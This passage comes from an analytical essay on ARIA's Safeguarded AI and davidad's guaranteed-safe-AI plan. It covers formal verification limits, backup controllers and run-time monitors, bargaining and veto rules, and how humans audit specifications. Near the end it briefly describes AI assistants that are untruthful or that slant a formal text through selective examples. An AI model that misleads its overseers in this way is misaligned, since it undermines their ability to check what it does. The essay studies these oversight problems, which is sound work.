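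The design works only where the backup controller has a safe action to take, such as disconnecting some customers from a grid or pulling a car over. No backup controller can recall weapon instructions once an AI system has published them.

### Models are not the world

Dickson's main objection, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that every such proof concerns a simplified model. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its makers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that a transistor in the computer wouldn't fail. He also argues that a proof about the physical world would need data on starting conditions too detailed to collect.

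Ammann replies that the model has to be true but need not be exact. She wants a sound overapproximation, a model loose enough to include everything the real system might do. If the model allows a component any temperature below 50 degrees, it is correct whether the real temperature is 20 or 49, and a proof that covers the whole range needs no precise measurement. This is a good answer to the point about starting conditions, but physics and testing would still have to establish that the temperature stays below 50 degrees.

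One of Ammann's own examples shows the difficulty. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, so the simplification is useful. But as Ammann acknowledges, nobody has certified how large the simplification's errors can be, so it is not known to be sound.

Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that overapproximations can be both sound and informative. He worries that a model loose enough to be true will be too loose to prove anything. Whether he is right depends on the domain, so no general argument can settle it. For example, engineers know the limits of a transmission line much better than those of a crowd.

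*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies more generally that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably, as the most feared ones could, the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't show that people could write a usable specification. The accurate model might exist only inside the AI's network, where no human can audit it, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may not be both readable and accurate.

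They also show how to include doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With an error rate of one in a million per minute, the chance that the model fails over a day is up to about 14 in 10,000, 14 times the limit in the harm formula. Engineers will rarely be able to show that a model is even that reliable, so for most physical systems the doubt about the model will be larger than the risk that the proof allows.

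This is why advocates add run-time monitoring, which switches to the backup when incoming data diverge from the model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the guarantee is conditional, so monitoring is still useful for testing whether the condition holds. His criticism does apply to the name, because "guaranteed safe" suggests more than a conditional promise. Monitoring works only if the sensors register the divergence while there is still time to act.

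### The robot factory

A sceptical reviewer of davidad's plan, commenting on Kolly and Segerie's explanation of it, asked for concrete cases, such as how a superhumanly efficient AI would design and run a factory that makes robots, with a proof that it is safe. The reviewer found this quite implausible, and considered it the minimum that AI would have to do to be useful. The reviewer also asked about household robots and about software that AI systems write for people's computers.

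*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes the example of a household robot. Its world model covers the layouts of homes and the constraints on the robot, and its specification requires that no harm comes to humans, which restates the problem. The self-driving car example is more developed, with a ranked book of traffic rules, a defined set of driving scenarios, and a smaller core of safety rules for the backup system to maintain when the car leaves those scenarios.

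Ammann's answer, like Dalrymple's in 2024, is to choose well-understood domains, and she thinks there are more of these than people expect. Part of the factory meets that standard. Engineers could specify that no machine moves while a person is inside its cage, but they could not specify in the same way what the finished robots will do after they leave the building, when most of the danger arises. The reviewer's objection therefore succeeds against the 2022 plan, which was meant to cover the whole world. If a programme certifies only particular systems, the objection limits which ones it can certify.

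### What the programme has produced

The reviewer also thought that small prototypes should have come before abstract mathematics. Dalrymple chose the other order because most of his thesis depended on whether the modelling language was possible. ARIA set aside up to £3.5m for the first year of theory and expected to fund 10 to 16 projects. ARIA's list of these projects includes one at the University of Manchester on a unified semantics, a single account of what statements in the language mean. One lead author was then to write a dissertation-length definition of the language. In May 2026 Ammann still described this definition as a goal of the programme.

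Among the works that motivate or extend the programme, she lists a paper by Capucci and Myers from April 2026, *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. A Lyapunov function is a score, rather like energy, that certifies a system's stability by falling until the system settles down. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the proof for each component relies on assumptions about its neighbours, which the neighbours' own proofs must establish. Combining the two could help with large systems, because engineers could certify a generator and a transmission line separately and derive the stability of both together. Stability is only part of safety, since a stable grid can still leave a district without power.

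In the applications area, ARIA describes work with industrial partners on AI that would cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. This is a commercial goal and not yet a proven bound on harm. Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. The 2026 thesis contains no such demonstration for a physical system. Its main precedent is still HACMS, which ended before Safeguarded AI began.

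Software is easier to specify. For the firewall that davidad proposed for power grids, a simplified and invented specification might look like this:

- Whatever packets of data arrive, the firewall lets one in only if it matches an approved rule or answers a request from inside.
- No sequence of packets makes the firewall crash or use memory outside its own area.
- While traffic stays below a stated rate, every approved packet gets through within 10 milliseconds.

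Without the requirement to deliver packets, a firewall that blocked everything would meet the specification. None of the three requirements needs a credal set, because each must hold for every sequence of packets, however unlikely. But a harmful command sent with a stolen password would still get in if it matched an approved rule, as would anything arriving through a modem that a technician had connected behind the firewall.

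A proved property of software can be narrower still. Suppose, in another invented case, that an AI system proves that single-threaded programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. No amount of testing could establish this for every such input. But the proof does not cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or wrong answers that involve no memory error. An engineer who wants to cover those cases has to write another specification.

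## Who sets the limits and who checks the text

The harm formula for the power grid contains a figure, 1 in 10,000, and a definition of harm, neither of which comes from mathematics. Engineers can work out what a stricter limit would cost, but the people who live with the power cuts have a claim to decide what is acceptable. Most of them cannot read the language the final text is written in.

### From a concern to a draft

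davidad's 2022 plan starts with an agenda-setting system, which helps human representatives agree on the principles and outcomes they will negotiate about. Elicitors then help people put their wishes into formal terms. Suppose a woman whose husband uses a ventilator at home fears power cuts. An elicitor asks how long his battery lasts and drafts a rule that no home on the ventilator register may lose power for more than four hours at a stretch.

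The hostile elicitors then look for loopholes in the draft. One might find a history in which the power fails for three hours and fifty minutes, returns for a minute and fails again. The rule allows this even though the battery can't recharge in a minute, so the representatives add a limit on the total hours without power in a day. The elicitors won't find a neighbour with an unregistered ventilator unless the modellers have allowed for such people.

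A version-control system records each edit, who has reviewed it, where stakeholders defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. It also has to handle changes to the world model. If modellers add home batteries, "lose power" could mean that the grid supply stops or that the socket goes dead. The woman's approval of the old sentence doesn't carry over to either new meaning, so somebody has to ask her again.

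### The bargaining solver

Different people's rules will often conflict. davidad's bargaining solver calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and chooses one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Many policies can pass that test, so the solver needs another rule to choose among them. One standard choice is John Nash's rule, which multiplies together the stakeholders' gains over what they would have without an agreement and picks the policy with the largest product.

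In this invented case, a grid company and a patients' group each start at a utility of 0.1.

| Policy | Company | Patients | Gains | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.5 | **0.25** |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.07 |

All three policies are Pareto-optimal, and Nash's rule selects B. The rule does not require a common unit for the company's welfare and the patients'. If the patients' group reported all its utilities on a scale twice as large, every product would double and B's would still be the largest.

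However, the result depends heavily on the starting point. If the company could get 0.55 without any agreement, C would be ruled out because it would leave the company worse off. The products for A and B would be 0.035 and 0.025, so A would win. A stakeholder therefore gains from having a strong fallback, or from getting the solver to assume one. The result also depends on the number of seats. With the original starting points, B would still win if three companies with identical interests sat opposite the one patients' group, but with four companies A would beat B by 0.041 to 0.031.

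After the solver proposes a policy, stakeholders receive reports on it and on where the world is heading without it. They then decide whether to deploy it, either by a weighted majority vote or by another procedure that a weighted majority prefers, so someone also has to set the weights.

Kolly and Segerie's political objection was that the plan did not settle who would represent the stakeholders, how much each would count or how to measure their losses. The stakeholders might be countries, religions, companies or future generations. In a reply that they print, davidad accepts that his approach requires "something substantive" about who gets high bargaining power, and he suggests citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. He also sees the bargain as an advantage, because decision-makers may prefer joining a coalition to racing if they expect the coalition to leave everyone better off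 than the status quo.

That argument works best for parties strong enough to join an AI race. The patients' group has no AI programme to give up, so without a bargain it is left with the way the grid affects it now. A bargain can leave everyone better off than before and still preserve most of the existing inequality.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling the weights democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers, but somebody must then choose the council. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and looks for procedures that people accept anyway, as they accept voting. A parliament or regulator can supply such a procedure for a national power grid, but the 2022 plan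 was for the whole world, which has no equivalent body.

### From a gate to a research area

The 2024 thesis grouped these tasks under a "sociotechnical gate". Dalrymple warned that a recipe for making AI obey arbitrary specifications carries a substantial risk, because the specifications may not reflect everyone they affect. At the gate, diverse groups would deliberate about acceptable risks, consider possible bargains and decide whether each deployment, release or publication should go ahead.

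The gate was also supposed to ensure that expected benefits exceeded risks. The harm formula does not count benefits, so a controller could satisfy one test and fail the other. In a later revision, Dalrymple dropped the phrase about benefits and moved the work into the tooling area as TA1.4.

ARIA's October 2024 call offered £3.4m for two to six teams, over up to 18 months from March 2025. Dalrymple planned a further £1m to study how the finished systems would affect society. One open problem in the call is how to draw up societal risk curves for AI, as the nuclear and aviation industries do for their hazards. These curves set a maximum frequency for accidents of each size. For example, a curve might allow one accident per thousand years that kills at least one person, and one per million years that kills at least a hundred. Such a curve would address one of the gaps in the harm formula,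 which ignores the number of victims.

People would first have to agree on the curve. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI has no socially accepted risk thresholds, so developers can use the terms of safety engineering while choosing limits that nobody can verify. It also cites a distinction that Chauncey Starr, an early writer on risk, drew between risk to society and risk to an individual. The distinction matters because a grid could stay under its curve even if nearly all the danger fell on the people of one street.

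In the 2026 thesis, Ammann keeps the deliberation and the bargaining, and adds that the methods must work with partial or uncertain information about what people want. She wants specifications to reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This demanding standard resembles the extrapolated ideal that davidad's short list of prohibitions was designed to avoid, although it applies to narrower questions. Her description of TA1.4 no longer includes the go/no-go decision. ARIA had by then dropped the single machine-learning organisation that such a decision could have governed, so whoever adopts the tools decides whether to deploy.

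### What the funded teams have worked out

ARIA chose six teams. Four work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI, and ways to verify safety without revealing private information. The other two deal directly with how groups decide on a specification.

Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a project to design deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications. The foundation's summary of the project describes this task but no results. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2024) cites Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as early examples of public involvement in AI decisions. Participants defining a formal specification have to settle numbers and definitions as well as general principles.

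Markus Brill's team studies how to combine people's safety preferences and has produced mathematical results. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to when each person ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. They give three grounds for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

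Their preferred rule for the first two is the approval-weighted veto core. A group can block an option only if none of its members accepts it. The group succeeds if its size, divided by the number of people who accept the option, is larger than the share of options that its members do not all rank above the one they oppose.

In an invented example, 100 residents vote on ten rules for sharing out power cuts. Twenty-five of them depend on medical equipment, rank the rules identically and accept none. The other 75 accept all ten. All ten rules would pass under a simple majority. Under the veto rule, the minority can block up to 25/75, or a third, of the list. It can therefore block the three rules it ranks lowest (30% of the list), but not a fourth (40%).

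If only five residents depended on medical equipment, they could not block anything, because 5 divided by 95 is less than a tenth. There would have to be at least ten of them. Protection in proportion to a group's size works better for large factions in a divided city than for people with a rare disability, and the people in most danger from a power cut may well be one in a thousand. The harm formula protects them better because harm to any one person counts against the controller, but group size matters again if residents vote on how to define harm.

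Whoever draws up the list of options also has power. If somebody adds five rules that the 25 residents like even less and that everyone else accepts, the 25 can block only four of the new rules, and all ten original rules pass. In davidad's plan, the agenda-setting system could do this, deliberately or not.

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets, including political surveys and people's priorities for allocating kidneys. In 37 of 60 kidney cases, simple majority approval let through at least one option that a minority could have blocked with less than its proportional share of veto power. The same happened in 50 of 319 cases where people judged AI answers to ethical prompts. In all 60 kidney cases, a purely proportional veto let through at least one option that most people rejected. The approval-weighted rule avoided both faults, as the theorems guarantee. The experiments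 therefore show how often simpler rules go wrong, but not whether people would accept the new rule's decisions. The theory assumes that everyone votes honestly, but a group that can block only its three worst options has a reason to rank tactically.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), another paper with ARIA support, presents a method that searches for a random mixture of options that every stakeholder accepts, or shows that none exists. Stakeholders only accept or reject each proposal. For example, an operator might send 90% of requests to a fast but risky model and 10% to a robust one, which could keep the average risk below everybody's limit. This helps when people object to the amount of risk, but not when somebody thinks the risky model should never run.

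### Checking the text

Ammann expects that when a machine checks the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to audit. The human-AI interaction work, TA1.3, is developing tools that let people move between plain language, diagrams and formal text, trace where each choice came from, and see edge cases and hidden assumptions. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the funding call, gives a combined budget of £14.2m for this work and the software infrastructure.

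Ammann says that if the tools succeed, a small human team will be able to steer and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents. But the patients' group agreed to a sentence in English, and the small team approves its formal translation, so somebody has to check that the two match.

Among the works behind the programme, Ammann lists a March 2026 paper by S. K. Lahiri, whose title calls the formalisation of intent "a grand challenge for reliable coding in the age of AI agents". One way to test a specification against its purpose is to show people concrete histories, ask for their verdicts and compare these with the formal rule. Here is how that might go for the first draft of the ventilator rule:

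| Invented history | Formal rule | Residents | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut of five hours | Forbids | Reject | They agree |
| Two long cuts with a minute of power between them | Allows | Reject | The rule is too weak |
| A planned five-hour cut while the patient is in hospital | Forbids | Accept | The rule is too strict |

People can take part in such a test without reading logic, but it has the same weakness as the evaluations that Dalrymple criticised. Even though the proof covers every scenario in the model, people's confidence in the specification still rests on a sample.

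A comment under the 2022 post said that people judge formal statements badly, even those only a few hundred lines long, and asked why not rely on informal judgement of the plans themselves. davidad hoped that the best formal descriptions would be surprisingly compact. He also pointed to code review at Google, where, he wrote, at least three people had reviewed each of several billion lines.

The comparison shows that organisations can divide an enormous text among many readers. But Google also learns from crashes and complaints, and can usually undo a bad change, whereas a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until the harm happens. Reviewers who each understand one part can also miss what the parts permit together, as with the two long cuts.

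AI assistants could help with the reading, but davidad warned that their output "cannot substitute for actually understanding the formal representation", because the assistants are often untruthful. An assistant can also slant a text without stating anything false. For example, if it illustrates the ventilator rule only with single long cuts, residents will approve the rule without thinking of the gap. Hostile elicitors are a partial defence if they don't share the assistant's blind spots. Ammann acknowledges that the programme's gains from AI depend on how aligned and reliable the models are, and lists whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question.

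Publishing the specification would let the patients' group hire its own expert to check it. The programme's tools are open-source or permissively licensed by default, but applications may contain proprietary or sensitive parts, and a grid operator has good reason not to show attackers which events its safeguards do not cover. Cryptography can be used to prove that a system meets a specification without revealing private details. Such a proof could satisfy a regulator who has read the specification, but a patient who is not allowed to read it would learn only that the grid meets rules chosen by someone else.
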